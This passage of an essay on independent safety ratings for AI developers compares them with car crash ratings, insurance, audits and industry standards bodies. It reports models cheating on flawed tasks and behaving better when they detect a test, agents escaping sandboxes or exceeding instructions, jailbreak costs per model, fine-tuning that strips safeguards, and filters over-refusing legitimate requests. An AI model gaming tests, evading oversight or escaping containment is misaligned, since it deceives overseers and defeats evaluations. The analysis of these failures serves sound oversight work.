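Other evidence points to the more familiar danger that a model looks better in a test than it is. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that made cheating easy. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line lowered its predecessor's rate only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated on most of the other tasks that made cheating easy, but it did cheat on an ordinary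 programming task whose scoring had a flaw. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It is consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's result, because the added line told the model both that it was being tested and what the test measured.

Anthropic's safety audits of its own models suggest that the problem is growing. Investigators read a model's internal states and look for cases in which awareness of being tested affected a real choice. They found this in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. A rater would need to know both to correct a score.

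One remedy is to build the test from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how a developer can take recent conversations, remove identifying details, keep the beginning of each and let the new model continue. Little in such a test looks artificial, but outside raters do not have those conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, examine whether public collections of chats could take their place. These collections may work less well for some harms, such as fraud, because fraudsters are unlikely to donate their chats.

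OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a limit of fixed tests, which is that models can recognise them. The company combines these tests with monitoring and with audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. Developers also have a commercial reason to want credible tests, because a good score is worth less if customers stop believing scores. The Information quotes Silas Alberti of the coding company Cognition as saying that evaluations matter for convincing customers that a product is better than its rivals.

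An AI's ability to recognize tests probably undermines tests of safeguards less than tests of an agent's own conduct. A tester posing as a criminal can send exactly what a criminal would send, and a filter outside the model will treat the two alike. An AI rating could therefore start with resistance to misuse, and give agents' conduct more weight once raters can compare test results with behavior in real use.

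### Safeguards that get in the customer's way

A softer bonnet costs a carmaker a few tens of euros and does not restrict where the driver can go. But AI safeguards sometimes stop customers from doing legitimate work, and even accurate safeguards can do so often.

Suppose that one request in 1,000 is malicious, and that a filter blocks 95% of malicious requests and 1% of legitimate ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it blocks 95 of the 100 malicious ones and 999 of the 99,900 legitimate ones, so customers with legitimate requests see more than ten refusals for every malicious request blocked. If the developer improves the filter so that it blocks only 0.1% of legitimate requests, they see about 100 refusals, or roughly one for each malicious request blocked.

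So customers may care more about how often a filter blocks legitimate requests than about how well it stops harmful ones, and a rater should measure both. Artificial Analysis already does so in its Safety Index, as does Scale Labs' *Fortress*, a benchmark for risks to national security and public safety. A developer could also relax some filters for customers whose identity and purpose it has checked, such as a security firm investigating an attack.

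Later developers can avoid some of the cost of inventing good safeguards. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the best defences took more than a year of steady investment, but every weakness FAR.AI found belongs to a known class of attack for which defences already exist. This weakens the cost argument for developers that are behind. It does not remove the argument, because safeguards may also turn away honest customers, and FAR.AI ranks models only by how hard they are to attack.

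The comparison with cars therefore still holds, but is less encouraging. Carmakers said pickups could not do well in pedestrian tests until the Ford Ranger did. AI developers may be exaggerating the difficulty in a similar way, but losing frustrated customers is a real cost that carmakers did not have.

### An attacker needs only one weak model

If a tenth of drivers switch to cars with softer bonnets, the pedestrians whom those drivers hit will on average be less badly hurt, whatever the other nine tenths drive. The average risk to a pedestrian is

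(share of car 1 × risk from car 1) + (share of car 2 × risk from car 2) + …,

so it falls with every buyer who changes. A determined attacker does not choose an AI model at random in proportion to sales. If several models are capable enough for the purpose, what matters is

the lowest cost of getting past any one model's safeguards.

FAR.AI's results from July 2026 show how far these two measures can differ. It defined a universal jailbreak as an attack method that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject, and estimated the cost of finding one with its own tools. It found none for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost at more than $14,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards failed for less than $300. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find a method that worked in every subject tested, and $24 to find one for cyberattacks alone.

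If a rating had persuaded nine tenths of Grok's customers to leave, the cheapest method that worked in every subject would still have cost an attacker $58. If xAI alone had brought Grok up to Gemini's level, the cost would have been under $300. It would have risen above $14,000, about 240 times the original figure, only if both xAI and Google had matched the leaders. These costs assume an attacker with little skill. For some models, expertise multiplied the number of successful methods by about ten.

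This is the most serious difference between AI and cars, but it does not apply to every kind of harm.

| Harm to non-customers | Example | Effect if customers move to safer developers |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents caused by a customer's agent | An agent deletes another team's file | Falls roughly in line with use |
| Casual misuse | A pupil makes a fake image of a classmate with an app already on his phone | Falls if finding another app is enough trouble |
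| Determined misuse | A group seeks help with a chemical weapon | Little change until the weakest capable model improves |
| Harm during a developer's own experiments | The break-in at Hugging Face | No direct effect, since no customer is involved |

Strong safeguards at most developers have some value even against determined misuse. FAR.AI points out that an attacker who has to try several models may give up, settle for something less severe, or attract the attention of security staff. A careless developer that loses customers may also have less money to train its next model, which would then be less useful to attackers. But this could take years, and a developer with a rich parent company may not need the customers. For the worst harms, ratings need to be backed by some other measure that affects developers who do not care about their grade.

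### Models that change after the test

Some Australian car owners fit steel bars that undo part of the protection the bonnet was designed to give pedestrians. Users of an open-weight model can similarly undo its safeguards, and they can share the altered copy for free. Unlike a carmaker with a faulty car, the developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

Some developers let customers alter a model without giving them its weights, by selling fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) as a service. FAR.AI's newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) reports research on using fine-tuning to remove safeguards from both open-weight and proprietary models. Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, a developer that sells fine-tuning can at least inspect the customer's training examples and withdraw the altered model.

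A rater can allow for this by spending a modest sum, such as $1,000, on trying to remove the model's safeguards, then testing it again and grading the worse of the two results. A developer that relied only on training the model to refuse would probably lose points. One that had left dangerous material out of the training data, as Moonshot did, might keep most of its points. This would give open-weight developers a reason to look for protection that is hard to remove, which testing only the original model does not.

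It would be unfair to apply that grade to everyone who uses the model. Mistral's complaint that business customers can add their own controls is reasonable for a bank that runs an open-weight model behind good filters. The rater could grade the bank's whole system separately. But people who want no filters could still get the original weights, so the model itself should keep its low grade.

### Harms too rare to count

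Pastor could check pedestrian points against thousands of German crashes. Nobody can check a score for resistance to biological weapons in this way, and a rater could learn very little from a lack of disasters. Ten years without a catastrophe would not rule out a 26% chance of one each year, which almost anyone would consider intolerable. At that rate, there would still be about a 5% chance of ten years without one (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05).

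Raters can partly get around this by studying near misses. OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox without causing a catastrophe, and how they escaped tells raters something about the company's precautions. Raters can also study attempts at misuse that a developer blocked, accounts it closed and agents that exceeded their instructions, all of which are more common than disasters. But developers hold most of these records, and a rater that simply counted incidents would penalize more careful companies, which find more incidents because they look harder.

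Fraud, fake sexual images and accidents caused by AI agents are common enough for researchers to compare scores with outcomes, if someone can trace the harm to a model. But evidence that a fraud score works does not show that a score for biological misuse works too, which is a good reason for a rating to report common and catastrophic harms separately.

### Insurers

A developer that gives too little weight to its grade may still respond to an insurance premium. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when insurance makes firms more careful. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company did not fund the research.

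Insurance can make a firm careless, because the insurer will pay for its accidents. Economists call this *moral hazard*. Insurers try to counter it by monitoring clients, charging careful ones less, making clients bear part of each loss, and refusing to cover bad risks. Insurance reduces harm only if these measures prevent more harm than the added carelessness causes.

A firm may have too little financial reason to take precautions when it could cause far more harm than it could pay for. Suppose (again with invented figures) that a developer is worth $20 billion and has a 1% chance each year of causing a $200 billion catastrophe. The expected harm is $2 billion a year, but the developer cannot lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $200 million. A precaution that costs $500 million a year and halves the risk would reduce the expected harm by $1 billion a year but the developer's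 expected loss by only $100 million, so the developer would not pay for it.

| Developer's position | Yearly saving to the developer from the precaution | Worth $500 million? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $100 million | No |
| Full insurance, premium follows the risk | $1 billion | Yes |
| Full insurance, premium ignores the risk | Nothing | No |

Compulsory insurance works in the second row and makes things worse in the third. The difference is whether the insurer can tell a careful developer from a careless one, which an independent rating could help it do.

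Trout finds that insurance has the least potential for small risks and accidents to customers, because market pressure already gives firms some reason to prevent those. It has the most potential for catastrophes that harm people who are not customers, where market pressure is weakest. This makes insurance a promising complement to a rating that buyers might ignore. Trout adds that AI developers have other incentives to take too little care. They are racing for market share, the safety research they fund also benefits their rivals, and one company's disaster would damage the whole industry's reputation.

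But Trout does not expect the right kind of insurance to appear without government action. Ordinary policies usually exclude catastrophes. Trout therefore recommends a narrow legal requirement that would lead a few major developers to form one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. Members would have a reason to watch each other, since each would help pay for the others' accidents. The requirement would bar a developer from using an insurer that it alone owns, because the risk would stay with the company.

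Insurers have a mixed record elsewhere. Critics cited by Trout have found them charging too little to win business, encouraging clients to tick boxes, and even helping clients hide information. Competing AI insurers could therefore end up like competing credit raters. No insurer could readily pay $200 billion either, so real policies would have payout limits.

Insurance also passes on only the costs of harms for which a developer is legally responsible. A fraud victim who cannot find out which model wrote the fraudulent message will not make a claim, so the developer's premium will not reflect the loss. Insurance is therefore better at getting developers to protect people from large, traceable disasters than from the many small harms of everyday misuse.

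### Auditors inside the companies

Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to examine a developer's confidential records, internal systems and decisions, as accountants examine a company's books. The audit would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social effects such as addiction, and would include models that a company uses only internally. A rater that tests released products cannot see most of what went wrong at Hugging Face or in Philadelphia, but an auditor with this access might be able to.

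They propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much an audit proves:

- **Level 1** is the best that outside assessors currently achieve. They rely heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- **Level 2** gives auditors more confidential information and a view of the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
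- **Level 3** reduces the reliance on the company's word further, but is not yet feasible.
- **Level 4** would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It is not yet feasible either.

A developer that set out to deceive its auditors could therefore succeed at the levels possible now. This is a serious limitation, though credit raters and the auditors in Gujarat often failed at easier tasks. Brundage and colleagues recommend some of the remedies that the evidence from Gujarat supports, including paying auditors in ways that make them less dependent on the company and having a body that audits the auditors. Several of them work for organisations that assess or insure AI companies, so they have an interest in demand for such work. According to the report, being listed as an author does not imply agreement with all of it.

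OpenAI has begun a limited version of this. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they will get less than the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one of the agreements. Some Transluce staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks and examine how well the company's own tests detect deception, manipulation and attempts to cheat a scoring system.

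Such visits could give raters the information they lack about a developer's internal conduct. But OpenAI agreed to them voluntarily and can decline to renew them, which gives the assessors a reason to be tactful. Raters could reduce this problem by giving a low score to any company that refuses access.

### Large buyers

Public procurement is probably the quickest way to give a rating financial consequences, because a government can put a condition in a contract without regulating the whole industry. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI, with the strictest rules for uses such as health and defence. They also recommend that suppliers have insurance that explicitly covers AI-related risks. FAR.AI suggests that contracts could also require suppliers to meet its minimum standard for safeguards. These are proposals rather than rules in force.

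If a government requires strong safeguards only in the version it buys, a developer could sell a well-protected model to officials and a poorly protected one to everybody else, including people who want to defraud the citizens those officials serve. To protect non-customers, the government would have to require that the supplier's public models meet the standard too.

BHP's demand for five-star vehicles helped protect pedestrians because the star rating already covered pedestrian safety, so the company only had to ask for five stars. A combined AI grade would be just as convenient for a purchasing department that has no expertise in biological weapons and little reason to acquire it.

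Governments will not always press for more protection, however. When Anthropic insisted on restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon, its customer, punished it. A rating scheme cannot depend on a large buyer whose interests conflict with those of the people at risk. Health services, universities and local authorities may support it more reliably than defence ministries.

### Industry bodies and the law

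In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body that would examine the most advanced models before release and could slow the industry down if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). He based the proposal on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic and Google about creating a standards body (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

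By late September the three companies were planning to go ahead without government oversight, as The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* first reported. They hoped to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of the year or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would set standards for testing before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration. Nobody had said what enforcement powers the authority would have.

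An industry body could help raters, who badly need common definitions and reports of incidents. It is less likely to solve the problem of the weakest model. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the plan by 李, reports that the first round of assessments was not expected to include Meta or many developers of open-weight models, although they could be added later if their models became capable enough. It also mentions fears that the body could become a barrier to competitors. Both concerns could prove right, since small rivals may struggle to meet a standard written by the leading developers, while careless ones may simply ignore it.

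FINRA is a revealing choice of model because it relies on the government to be more than a voluntary industry group. American law requires almost every brokerage firm that deals with the public to belong to it, and a government agency oversees it.

Congress could compel leading developers to admit outside evaluators. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that OpenAI supports a bipartisan House proposal to do so, the FRONTIER Act. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Those tools include an obligation to correct the faults that testers find. In Gujarat, too, honest audits reduced pollution mainly at plants that had reason to fear punishment.

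Some states have moved sooner. Connecticut, for example, has a pilot programme for independent verifiers, and California can fine developers that violate their own safety frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. This is plausible, because several of the leading developers are based there. Connecticut's pilot has less direct influence, but it could show whether independent verification is practical.

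Laws and ratings can complement each other. In Europe, the pedestrian law set a minimum for every new car model, while star ratings rewarded carmakers that went further. For AI, a law could require all developers of highly capable models to use defences already standard among leading developers, and a rating could reward progress beyond that. But a domestic law would raise the minimum only for domestic developers. The worst misuse depends on the minimum worldwide, because an attacker might use an open-weight model from a country with no such law.

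### An invented scorecard

A combined AI rating would need to count usefulness, because that is what most buyers look for. A rater that already compares capability, such as Artificial Analysis, could introduce one most easily. The numbers in the following scorecard are all invented, and the weights are only one possibility:

overall score = 0.5 × usefulness + 0.25 × user safety + 0.25 × protection of non-customers.

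Usefulness includes whether the model answers harmless requests on sensitive subjects. A grade requires both an overall score and a minimum score in each part, as under Euro NCAP's rules.

| Grade | Minimum overall score | Minimum in each part |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 |
| B | 70 | 55 |
| C | 60 | 40 |

Suppose an AI model is very useful and safe for its users but protects strangers badly. Its developer then adds safeguards for strangers, which lower the model's usefulness score by three points.

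| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 94 | 91 |
| User safety | 88 | 88 |
| Protection of non-customers | 46 | 70 |
| Overall score | 80.5 | 85 |
| **Grade without minimums** | **A** | **A** |
| **Grade with minimums** | **C** | **A** |

With the minimums, the developer can raise its rating from a C to an A by protecting people who are not its customers. Without them, it already has an A and gains nothing from the improvements that a buyer of A-rated models would notice.

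The score of 46 is the average of four tests, which show what the developer would have to change:

| Protection of non-customers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to severe misuse | 60 | 70 |
| Resistance to fraud and fake sexual images | 20 | 70 |
| Agents' care with other people's property | 70 | 70 |
| Conduct in the developer's own experiments | 34 | 70 |
| Average | 46 | 70 |

The largest gain comes from blocking sexual edits of photos of real people and detecting accounts that produce fraudulent messages in bulk. For its own experiments, the developer would have to check that its sandboxes are sealed, let an auditor inspect them, and tell victims promptly. For severe misuse, it could adopt defences that its rivals already use.

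In an average, high scores on some tests can make up for a very low score on another. A developer could score 100 for severe misuse, 100 for its agents, 60 for its experiments and only 20 for fraud and fake images, and still average 70. The rater would therefore also need a minimum score for each of the four tests, such as 60 for an A.

Blanket refusal would not raise the model's grade. If the developer scored 70 on protecting non-customers by refusing so many requests that usefulness fell to 60, the overall score would be 30 + 22 + 17.5 = 69.5, which is still a C.

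The rater would print the model's version and the date beside the grade. After a major change to the model, the rater would withdraw the grade until it had repeated the tests. If evidence from real use contradicted a test's result, that test should not count toward an A.

### The case against a single grade

Nobody can prove that usefulness deserves half of the total, and changing its weight can change which model ranks higher. Suppose a rival to the unimproved model scores 86 for usefulness, 80 for user safety and 76 for non-customers, with at least 60 in each of the four tests. Under the weights above, the rival leads by 82 to 80.5. If usefulness counts for 70% and the other parts for 15% each, the unimproved model leads by 85.9 to 83.6. A developer that dislikes its position can always propose other weights, and may have a fair argument for them.

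Minimums make the result less sensitive to the weights. With either set of weights, the rival gets an A and the unimproved model a C. But the rater still has to decide where to set the minimums. The unimproved model would get an A if the minimums for an A were 45 in each part and 20 in each of the four tests, instead of 70 and 60. Euro NCAP faced this choice too, but it had an accepted measure of injury. An AI rater has to decide how many fake sexual images are as bad as one successful cyberattack, which it can't determine by laboratory testing. It should at least publish its reasons and let users recalculate the total with other weights.

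False reassurance is a more serious objection. FAR.AI calls its leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health", but most people who see an A would not see that warning. A bank might remove its own fraud checks because its supplier has a top grade. A minister might treat the grade as proof that a model cannot help someone make a weapon, when the rater has only found that certain attacks failed. Drivers can also read too much into a five-star rating, but crash records eventually expose a bad car. For the rarest and worst AI harms, nothing may expose a wrong grade until the harm has happened.

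For that reason, it may be better to leave severe misuse out of the average. The rater could refuse a high grade to any model that fails a set of known attacks, and say of a model that passes only that it withstood those attacks. An A would then mainly reflect usefulness and protection from common harms, where people can check the grade against experience.
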